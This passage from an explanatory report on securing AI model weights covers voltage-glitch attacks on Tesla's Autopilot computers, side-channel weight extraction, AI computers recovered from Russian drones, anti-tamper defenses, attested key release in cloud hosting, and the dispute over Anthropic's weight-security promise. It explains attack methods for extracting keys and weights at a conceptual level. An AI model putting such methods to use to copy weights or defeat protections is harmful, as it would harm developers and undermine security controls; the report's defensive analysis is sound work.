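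An attacker with that much time can use physical methods. They can plug into debug ports that the maker forgot to lock, or briefly drop the chip's supply voltage so that it skips a security check (a voltage glitch). They can read the memory chips directly, or measure the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions to work out what it is calculating. A well-equipped laboratory can also open the chip. Breier and Hou put the price of voltage-glitching equipment at tens of dollars and up, and that of equipment that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred dollars.

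Breier and Hou also compared ten published attacks on car parts from 2008 to 2025. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation (one did both). In eight, the attacker obtained firmware or secrets that other units shared, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. They chose only successful attacks, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often attackers fail. None of the ten attacks targeted model weights, but the same methods can be used to reach them.

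Carmakers can easily overlook attacks that need physical access. ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. Two of them rate the feasibility of every such attack as "very low", however weak the design.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

The best-documented attack on a car's AI hardware took place in 2023, when three doctoral students at TU Berlin broke into a circuit board from a scrapped Tesla. The board runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the students used tools worth about €600, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, a repost of a report in the German magazine Stern.

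The computer uses secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the signature of the next before loading it. The students dropped the security processor's voltage just as it was checking the operating system, and it accepted a recovery version that let them log in. The students spent several months tuning their circuit, according to *Security Highlight* (2024) by Keysight, a company that sells hardware-testing equipment. Keysight was surprised that the chip had no protection against glitches and thought any professional laboratory could repeat the attack.

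The students recovered program code, user data and a key that identifies the individual board to Tesla's servers, according to CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), their summary of their talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress. They also found a video that the car had deleted but not overwritten. Keysight adds that some of the data stayed encrypted, and none of these accounts reports that the students recovered readable weights.

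The attack became much faster once the researchers had worked out the method. *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides from a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes almost the same attack on Tesla's next computer, Hardware 4. It succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds, although the researchers measured only one chip.

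The slides also explain how Hardware 4 protects its weights:

1. The car downloads encrypted weights from Tesla's servers, along with a weight key that the servers have encrypted for that particular computer.
2. A safety processor on the chip decrypts the weight key. The chip encrypts it again with a key of its own and stores the result.
3. To run the model, the chip recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside secure memory for the AI accelerator. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

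The weakness is in the second step, when the weight key is briefly readable in the safety processor's memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract. The chip's root key seems to be safe, because the encryption hardware loads it without putting it in ordinary memory. Someone with the weight key and the encrypted download could presumably decrypt the weights on another computer. The slides include a warning that the attack threatens the weights in particular, but no report that anyone has decrypted them.

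It is unclear how Tesla responded. The students told the company about their findings, but Halfacree wrote after the talk, in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, that Tesla had not responded publicly. Hardware 4 has no new protection against glitches, but it also dates from 2023, and Tesla had probably finished designing it before the students' warning. Tesla can't add a voltage detector to chips already on the road, but it might be able to change how its software handles the weight key.

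### Other cars and robots since 2025

Older Autopilot computers have a flaw that no update can fix, because it is in code built into the chip during manufacture. The chip is Nvidia's Tegra X2, which Tesla used in Autopilot 2 and 2.5. Katze (2025) describes the flaw in the talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*. While trying to rescue a headset whose maker was shutting down its activation servers, Katze used a physical attack on a development board to read the chip's boot ROM, the first code it runs. A mistake in that code lets an attacker take full control of the chip over USB. This attack is easier than the physical one and works on every Tegra X2. The talk's summary doesn't mention model weights.

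In *Three Glitches to Rule One Car*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues (2025) attacked the main computer of a connected electric car. According to Breier and Hou, the team compromised all three of its subsystems, two with voltage glitches and one with an electromagnetic pulse. The aim was again to control the machine, and Breier and Hou mention no extracted model in their summary.

There is even less evidence about robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over several types of robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared hard-coded keys, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one robot could use them on the others. An attacker with full control of a robot's computer could probably copy any unencrypted weights on it, but there appears to be no public report of anyone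 copying a robot's model this way.

### Working out weights from power and emissions

An attacker who can't get past the encryption may still be able to measure the chip while it uses the weights. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and its signal grows with the number of ones in the binary form of each result. The attacker guesses the weight, predicts the signals and compares them with the measurements:

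| Input | Ones in the result if the weight is 3 | Ones in the result if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |

The guess of 3 fits almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, while the guess of 5 gives −0.87. Real measurements contain far more noise, so the attacker needs many more of them. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack of this kind on the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. Recovering weights took about 15 million recordings over 10 days, with a probe placed precisely near the graphics chip. The attacker also had to know the model's architecture and choose its inputs.

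*Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* (Liu and Wang, 2024) reports success rates of up to 96.7% in a "closed world" and 87.5% in an "open world" from measuring only the power use of a Jetson Nano. In a closed-world test, the attacker normally chooses among models they already know, so these figures are not the share of weights recovered. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) finds that physical attacks like this depend heavily on the hardware, so a result on a Jetson Nano may not carry over to the newer Jetson Orin. An attacker would also have no reason to spend ten days measuring a board if its storage is unencrypted.

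### AI-guided drones captured in Ukraine

This seems to have been the situation in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city where a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a gas station on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the fullest English summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the Molniya drones that struck the city. Operators appear to have chosen the gas station as the destination and let the drone select the final target, probably the station's propane tanks. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images that help the drone stay on course and the code that showed which kinds of objects it had learned to recognize. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that computers from intact test drones weren't encrypted either.

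These accounts all depend on one newspaper investigation and on Ukrainian officials, and none of them mentions anyone copying the weights. The drones had no antennas, so the model must have been on board, and an investigator with an undamaged computer could probably have copied it. Ukraine would have little reason to announce it if that happened. The drones' builders could have made copying harder. Jetson Orin modules support secure boot and disk encryption, but the buyer has to set them up.

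For other weapons, the public evidence is mostly about hardware:

| Weapon | What examiners found | What they reported about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drone, 2026 | Jetson Orin, unencrypted | Terrain images and the types of target |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin inside a Chinese Leetop computer | It recognizes objects and can guide the drone to them |
| Shahed-136 with a camera, June 2025 | Jetson Orin | It compares objects in the video with preloaded models |
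| S-71M cruise missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin made in March 2025 | The part may indicate that the missile uses AI |

The V2U and Shahed entries come from Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) is the official source for the missile. Its wording is appropriately cautious, because a computer module alone doesn't show what software it ran. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives the date of manufacture. It also reports that Nvidia confirmed the Molniya part from photographs, denied selling such parts in Russia and said it could not track each one through resellers.

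In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted 6,377 component records, nine of them for Nvidia parts, in Ukraine's official database of parts from Russian weapons as of mid-November 2026. The database helps investigators trace suppliers, but it doesn't record extracted software.

Even less is public about what Russia has learned. Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and some have presumably come down intact. There appears to be no detailed public account of Russian examiners recovering a model from one.

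Encryption would also have hidden evidence of how the three civilians died. The TU Berlin students made a similar complaint about Tesla, whose protections keep competitors away from its models but also keep outside investigators from crash data.

### Why deception matters more than copying

Ukraine would gain little by running the Molniya's model in its own drones. The model was trained to detect Russia's targets, such as Ukrainian gas stations, and both armies can adapt public vision models for themselves. A list of the target types it detects is more useful, because defenders can tell from that list alone which objects to cover or move and where a decoy might help.

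Having a model's weights makes it much easier to find images that fool it. Defenders who got the weights from a captured drone could try thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer before painting anything. They could also learn at which distances and angles the model fails to recognize a tank. Each weakness they found might work against every drone with the same model, which would help them more than running the model themselves.

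A pattern that works on a computer may fail outdoors, where light, weather and the camera's angle change constantly. The drone's owner can also retrain the model, but may not know that the enemy has a copy. Once a drone has come down intact behind enemy lines, it is therefore safer for the owner to assume that the enemy has the model. The risks are different for cars, because a rival carmaker could use Tesla's weights to improve a competing product.

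### Defenses in order of use

The table lists the defenses in the order a developer would normally consider them. The earlier ones cost less and protect against more attackers, and the later ones provide little protection without them.

| Defense | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out what the mission does not need | A capture reveals less | The machine can't handle an unexpected task |
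| Locked debug ports and secure boot | Attackers can't run their own software | A glitch or a boot ROM flaw gets around the check |
| Encrypted storage with a key tied to the chip | A storage chip is unreadable once removed | The captured machine still decrypts its own storage |
| A key held only in volatile memory, which needs power to keep its contents | The key disappears when the power goes off | The enemy captures the machine with its battery running, or a restart in flight loses the key |
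| A new key for each mission | A machine stolen from a depot can't decrypt its model | A crew loads the wrong key, or a whole group of drones shares one |
| Tamper sensors | The machine detects an opened case or abnormal voltage | An attacker avoids the sensor, or cold and vibration set it off |
| Erasure on capture | The keys and loaded weights are gone | The machine has no power or time left, or erases itself by accident |

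Breier and Hou recommend closing the simplest route of attack first. Protecting a cipher against power measurements is a waste of money if anyone can read the key through an open debug port. They also do not count a protection as effective until somebody has tested it, and note that researchers have glitched processors certified to the car industry's highest safety level.

A mission key works best in combination with the kind of hardware-bound key that phones use. Let D be a secret stored in the drone and M a random key that the crew loads before launch. The drone calculates the model's key by comparing them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

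K = D ⊕ M

If D is 1010 and M is 0110, K is 1100. Someone who extracts D from a stored drone learns nothing about K, because all 16 possible values of M are equally likely and each gives a different K. A real key has 128 or 256 bits, which makes trying every value infeasible. To change M between missions, the crew also has to use the new K to re-encrypt either the model or a small file containing the model's permanent key. A drone in flight holds D, M and the readable weights, so this method doesn't protect a drone captured after launch unless it has lost power or erased them.

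Erasure should start with the keys. Overwriting 4 gigabytes of storage at 500 megabytes per second takes 8 seconds, and a falling drone may not have that long. Overwriting a 32-byte key is almost instant and leaves the encrypted file useless. The device must then overwrite the readable weights in working memory. Deleting files is not enough, as the recovered Tesla video shows. Even cutting the power may leave time for a cold-boot attack, because ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds without power, and for minutes when cold, as researchers at Princeton showed in 2008.

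The machine also needs a way to detect that an enemy has captured it. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to erase its model, so it has to rely on a timer, a sensor or signs that it has crashed. The warhead can't be relied on to destroy the model, since some of the Molniya drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Crews can't always destroy everything either. When a damaged US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane landed in China in 2001, its crew had not finished destroying equipment and documents by hand.

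An attacker may also try to glitch the erasure routine. *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies voltage glitches against the fail-safe functions of drone autopilots. The paper isn't about recovering models, but a routine that decides whether to erase a key could be vulnerable in the same way. A separate erasure circuit with its own small power reserve would be harder to disable, but it would add some weight and another part that can fail.

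Accidental erasure can be more common than capture. Suppose an enemy captures 10 of every 1,000 drones, and the tamper sensor goes off on 2% of the other 990. About 20 drones would lose their models by mistake to protect 10. Requiring two signs of capture, such as an opened case and no movement, reduces false alarms but gives the attacker a better chance of avoiding the trigger. A car can use a more sensitive sensor because it can stop safely and download its model again after a repair.

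The surest way to limit the loss from capture is to put less on the machine. A drone on a short mission may need to recognize only two kinds of vehicle, and an army can replace that model regularly. It may also help to give different groups of drones different variants of the model, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did for users' devices. But each extra variant needs testing, which is especially important when a mistake could kill the wrong people.

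### US anti-tamper policy

The US Defense Department prepares for the possibility that an enemy will capture some of its weapons. Its Directive 5200.47E, issued in 2015, requires weapons programs to consider anti-tamper measures, engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of "critical program information". This is roughly whatever gives US forces their technical advantage, and it can include software. The directive covers weapons for export as well as those for US forces. Its aims include making it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures, so the policy covers the risk of deception as well as the risk of copying.

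A program first identifies its critical information and how exposed it would be, then plans protections and tests them. The Air Force oversees the policy for the whole Defense Department. Much of the technical guidance is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the department expects for a drone's vision model.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2004 that program managers struggled to decide which technologies were critical, and that adding protection late could raise costs and delay a weapon. Some protections for AI models must also be planned early. A developer can encrypt a model file shortly before delivery, but protection against glitches has to be built into the chip, and designers must set aside space and power for tamper sensors from the start.

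## Placing frontier weights with cloud partners

When a developer places model weights in a large cloud data center, its main worry is the host, which owns the machines, employs the people who maintain them and may sell a competing model. An enemy is unlikely to capture the data center, though it could bring down a drone carrying weights. Developers accept the risk from the host because many large customers prefer to use AI through the cloud company that already stores their data.

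### Who holds which weights

A developer can reach those customers in three ways: the cloud company can run the model, the developer can run it on the cloud company's machines, or the developer can keep the weights where they are and let the cloud company handle only logins and bills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does all three. In the table, AWS is Amazon's cloud division and Azure is Microsoft's cloud. Amazon sells AI models through Bedrock, and Microsoft sells them through Foundry.

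| Arrangement in 2026 | Who runs the model | Where the weights are | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | An AWS account that Anthropic cannot enter | Stated |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, possibly outside AWS | Stated |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's data centers | Inferred from who runs it |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Unclear | Only the operator is clear |
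| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's data centers | Stated |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Stated |
| OpenAI's models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | An AWS account set aside for OpenAI | Inferred from AWS's general rule |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Unclear | Presumably Microsoft's data centers | Inferred from the partnership |
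| Apple's largest server model | Apple's private cloud system | Google's data centers | Stated |

Amazon describes its arrangement more explicitly than the other hosts. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model developer, which the developer cannot access. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the servers. This keeps customers' prompts away from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from monitoring its own weights directly. Customers who want Anthropic to run the model can choose a different product, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. For that product, AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, but the request may go to a different cloud.

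Google also offers both kinds of service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the managed version, whose models include Claude Fable 5.2. Google Cloud describes Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, so Google is running one of the strongest rivals to its own Gemini models.

Microsoft's customers could use Claude before Microsoft hosted it. In a preview still running in June 2026, Anthropic kept the models on its own infrastructure. By November, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed two hosting options, Azure and Anthropic's infrastructure, but only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models could run on Azure. The Fable and Mythos models stayed on Anthropic's infrastructure, which may not be in a building Anthropic owns, since the company's documentation elsewhere refers to its "primary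 cloud".

Until April 2026, developers had to use Azure for most OpenAI services, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell through any cloud. These terms cover rights but don't specify where the weights are. A license may also entitle a partner to do more with a model than a host could, so assessing Microsoft's custody would require seeing the contract. Amazon announced its own deal with OpenAI the day after the change. In June, InfoQ (2026) listed GPT-5.5 in AWS's Ohio region and GPT-5.4 in Ohio, Oregon and a region for US government customers.

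Apple and Google are an unusual case because Google is both the supplier of the AI technology and the host. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published in January, the two companies said Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, which could have meant that Google would give Apple Gemini's weights. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple's executives later described a more limited arrangement, in which Apple trained the models for its own chips on proprietary data and refined them using Gemini's outputs. In effect, Apple imitated Gemini by querying it, with Google's permission.

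Apple moved the weights of its most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, to Google's cloud, where the model runs on Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as the first use of Private Cloud Compute in another company's data centers. Apple required a configuration in which the chips could not read the contents of its servers.

The number of sites that hold a model is harder to establish. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions for Claude in Bedrock, each a group of data centers. In seven of them, AWS can process a request without sending it elsewhere, so each of those seven must hold the weights of at least some Claude models. The other 20 may only forward requests, so they don't necessarily hold a copy.

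### Releasing a key to an attested server

A developer that lets another company run its model can still try to keep the weights from that company's staff. The usual design encrypts the weights and gives the key only to a server that passes attestation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes the procedure for cases where the model's owner, the customer and the host do not trust one another.

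1. The developer and the host agree on the source code of a loader, a small program that can load and run a model. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with the file could take it apart and find them.
2. Each side builds the loader from that source code and checks that the results match exactly. The build also gives them the loader's measurements, which are hashes that identify the software.
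3. The developer encrypts the weights W with a data key K, then encrypts K with a master key M. A key service holds M. The encrypted weights can go into ordinary cloud storage.
4. The host starts the loader inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the hardware for a signed statement that contains its measurements and the public key.
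5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
6. If they match, the service uses M to recover K, encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader.
7. The loader recovers K with its private key, decrypts W inside the TEE and runs the model.
8. The key service logs the request. For an especially risky model, the developer can keep the service offline except when a server needs to start.

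The loader can communicate with the outside world only through the host's software, so the host carries all these messages. If the public key were sent separately from the signed statement, the host could substitute its own public key and read K. The hardware signs the public key and the measurements together, so a substitution makes the signature invalid.

Measurements work in a similar way. As the server starts, its security chip typically combines the hash of each piece of software with a running value P:

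P_new = Hash(P_old ‖ Hash(component))

The symbol ‖ joins two strings of data. If someone alters the firmware, the operating system or the loader, the final value of P changes and the key service refuses the request. The value identifies the software but doesn't show whether the software has flaws. The developer has to remove an old loader from the approved list if it finds a flaw in that version. Otherwise an attacker could start the old loader, pass attestation and use the flaw to copy the weights.

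The host and the developer both need to build the loader, as well as read its source code, because either could tamper with it if they built it alone. The host could add a few lines that send the weights out, and the developer could add a few that copy customers' prompts. If they can't reproduce the finished program exactly, they can use analysis tools to compare it with the source code, but this takes more work and gives less certainty.

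The graphics chips also need protection. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE and can receive the weights encrypted. If a chip lacks one, the weights travel to it from the main processor unencrypted, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is "not airtight". Their analysis leaves out the connections between graphics chips, which is a large omission for a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 13 chips. The designers of a real system would also have to protect the connections between those chips and secure the machines against physical attack.

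### Who controls the key service

The steps above protect the weights from the host only if the host cannot make the key service break its own rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's standard service, in the developer's cloud account | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for checking attestations | The host, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, could get the weights decrypted |
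| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The host can't change the rules | The developer has to build a secure service, protect its connection and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key, so the service may have to run continuously |

Keeping the decryption key with the cloud host is convenient but protects the weights poorly against that host. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at AWS can find the encrypted weights and their key, then edit one policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. They don't need to attack the trusted execution environment. Staff at the host could in principle decrypt the weights too, by bypassing the policy.

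A developer that runs its own key service also gets a reliable log of every request for the key, including which software the server was running and whether the request succeeded. The log does not show what happens to the weights afterwards.

### Amazon's "zero operator access"

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, says that AWS operators have no technical means of accessing customer data in Mantle, the newer engine behind Bedrock. AWS left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server, such as remote shells and serial consoles, and manages the system through automated processes. Mantle accepts only software updates with a valid signature. The services that handle model weights run on servers whose security chips provide signed measurements.

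The promise covers prompts and answers. The description mentions weights only once, in connection with attestation, and doesn't specify who holds the keys to them or whether the model's developer checks the measurements. Shutting operators out of a server protects everything on it, so the design probably helps protect the weights too. But a developer negotiating with AWS should ask for a separate commitment about the weights.

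This description may not cover the newest models either. According to Anthropic, Bedrock serves Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only through its other endpoint (an endpoint is an address customers send requests to). It isn't clear how much of Mantle's design applies to that endpoint.

Zero operator access has exceptions even for customer data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock as a whole uses zero operator access, subject to checks for misuse. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days unless a customer qualifies for an exemption, and AWS staff may review what its classifiers flag. These checks do not expose the weights, but because such exceptions exist, a developer should ask for all of them in writing.

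An outsider can test some of these claims and has to take others on trust:

| Claim | What someone outside the host can check | What rests on the host's word |
|---|---|---|
| The loader does not leak the weights | The source code and a matching rebuild, if the host shares them | Little, if the rebuild matches |
| A particular server runs that loader | The signature on its statement | That the signing key is safe and the hardware measures correctly |
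| Only that loader can get the key | The key service's rules and logs, if the developer runs it | Everything, if the host runs it |
| Staff cannot log in | A report by independent testers | That the system has not changed since |
| The weights are only at the agreed sites | Where each key request appears to come from | That the machines are really there |

In 2023, the testing firm NCC Group published its examination of the Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying AWS's isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the report as outside confirmation that AWS restricts operator access. The report is better evidence than a company's blog post, but it came out two years before Mantle.

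### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who might want the weights. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should probably withstand. It also gives a rough idea of each attacker's resources:

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
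| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state's highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

One of RAND's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. Serving a model from several clouds and many regions makes this harder. From SL3 up, the developer also has to consider insiders, and at a cloud partner the people with access to the machines work for another company.

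At SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the requirements, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, reviewers must audit the code before anyone signs it, and the TEE must generate and store the encryption key itself. The last requirement rules out using the host's standard key service or one on the developer's own machine. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights.

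For models at these levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider how to keep the weights from the developer's own staff. The developer could train the model on ordinary but heavily protected servers, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the readable original. Or it could train the model inside a TEE, so that no readable copy ever exists outside one. The first option is simpler, but the original is vulnerable until the developer destroys it. Their paper doesn't work out how to train inside a TEE.

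### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. Version 2.2, from May 2025, promised that models at its third safety level, ASL-3, would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Claude's weights were in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and, Habryka believed, Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. Habryka thought a competent team could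 extract the weights without much difficulty. The policy promised protection against such teams, since they would be corporate spies.

The part about Microsoft appears to have been wrong at the time. Habryka inferred from Claude's arrival in Foundry that the weights had gone to many Microsoft data centers, but according to Anthropic's documentation for the preview, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. The argument doesn't depend on Microsoft, though, because Amazon itself was running Claude.

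Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no cloud company could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the policy's May update dealt with the concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders.

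Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, gave the same reason in public. The update excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise, defining them as insiders with access to "systems that process model weights", or the ability to request it. Karnofsky understood "insider" to include people with authorized access at a partner company, and pointed to a US government definition that seemed to support this. Habryka and the people Habryka had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, compared with 50 to 100 on the narrower reading. Karnofsky disputed this, saying most of the people excluded would be inside Anthropic.

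Karnofsky then explained that the excluded group was meant to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and could not say why the policy referred to systems instead. This meant Habryka's objection applied again. An executive who can get to the servers but isn't authorized to access the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would have to be able to stop that executive's team. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not confident.

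Another commenter defended the cloud companies, citing AWS's Nitro System, in which NCC Group found "no gaps" that would undermine AWS's security claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs implied that data centers weren't yet ready to resist them. NCC Group's finding is reassuring about the risk from a dishonest technician, but much less so about Habryka's scenario, in which the company that designs the hardware and vouches for its measurements steals the weights.

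They also disagreed about whether anyone would try. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka put the chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and offered a hypothetical example. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, and stealing the weights would make that 10 percentage points more likely. The theft would be worth

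0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays on average only if getting caught costs less than 30% of that value, because 0.10 × 0.30 is also 3%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, expected a far greater loss and prison for the executives responsible. Prison makes the gamble even worse for them, because they would bear that penalty personally while shareholders collected most of the gain.

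Habryka thought Anthropic had promised too much in its policy but did not consider its hosting reckless, which seems the fairest conclusion. Declining to defend against a partner's executives is reasonable for a company that has to rent computers, but few readers would have inferred that exclusion from a promise to resist corporate espionage. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer, and doubted that such detailed commitments were a good idea. Anyone relying on a later version should check whether it still includes a promise of protection against particular attackers and specifies which of a partner's employees count as insiders.

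### Terms for a custody agreement

A contract between a developer and a host can settle these points before a dispute arises. Some of its terms matter even when the technical protection is good, because they determine who finds out if that protection fails.

| Term | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|
| Key control | Who holds the master key, who can change the rules for releasing it, and who can shut the service down |
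| Staff access | Which roles can reach the machines or their management tools, and whether contractors and executives count as insiders |
| Locations | Which sites may hold the weights, and whether the host needs permission to add one |
| Logging | Which events each side records, and whether the developer receives the records directly |
| Incident notice | Which events the host must report, and within how many hours |
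| Deletion | When the host must delete its copies, including backups, and how it proves that it has |
| Audit | Who can inspect the sites and the software, how often, and who sees the results |
| Monitoring of users | Who watches for customers trying to imitate the model |

Rules on staff access should cover more than logging in, because someone who can't log in to a server may still be able to duplicate it, restart it with different settings or change its security policy. The partner should also report any theft of encrypted weights, because the thief can keep the file until they steal the key or someone breaks the cipher.

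Few of the contract terms that companies have described publicly cover model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that AWS includes its promise of no operator access in the service terms for the Nitro System, which makes the promise contractually binding. The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced concern licensing, revenue and which cloud gets new products first. A cloud company's compliance certificates also may not cover everything it sells. AWS warns that its standard compliance programs and audit reports don't cover Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic provides the service.

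Monitoring is easy to leave out because it concerns the model's answers rather than its weights. AWS stores the Bedrock traffic that it retains for misuse checks and doesn't share it with the model's developer. Yet a customer can request a limit of up to 500,000 output tokens per minute for Claude without further approval from Anthropic. Over a full day, that comes to

500,000 × 60 × 24 = 720 million

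tokens, or about 540 million words. This would be plenty for training an imitation. The developer therefore depends on AWS to notice, unless the agreement gives it usage figures or warnings. On Azure, where Anthropic runs the service, its own safety systems flag suspicious content for Anthropic to review.

Deletion can be complicated because the host may control how long it offers a model. Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it serves, and these can differ from Anthropic's, so the weights could stay on Google's servers after Anthropic has stopped offering the model. A developer that controls the master key can refuse to release it to any new server and can destroy it once the developer no longer needs the host's encrypted copies. The host still has to shut down servers that are already running, because they have the readable weights in memory.

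## Installing closed models on customers' premises and air-gapped networks

Some customers will not send their data to anyone's cloud. A bank may have to keep its records in a particular country, and armies keep secrets on networks with no internet connection. These customers want the model installed on their own premises. Cirrascale, a US company that runs Google's Gemini on private servers, aims the service at defense, finance, healthcare and higher education.

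Installing a model on a customer's premises is riskier for the developer than running it in a partner's cloud. The customer controls the server room and decides who may open the machine. If the network is air-gapped, the developer also can't monitor the machine, withhold a key after a failed check or send an urgent fix. A cloud company that stole a model would lose the trust of every other developer it hosts, but this deterrent doesn't apply to most customers because they don't run hosting businesses.

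### The main offers

Google announced in April 2025 that Gemini would be available on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud (Shirodkar, 2025). This version of Google's cloud runs at other organizations' sites, either connected or air-gapped. In August 2025, Google released the air-gapped version of Gemini and a preview of the connected version. SC Media lists Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI among the early users.

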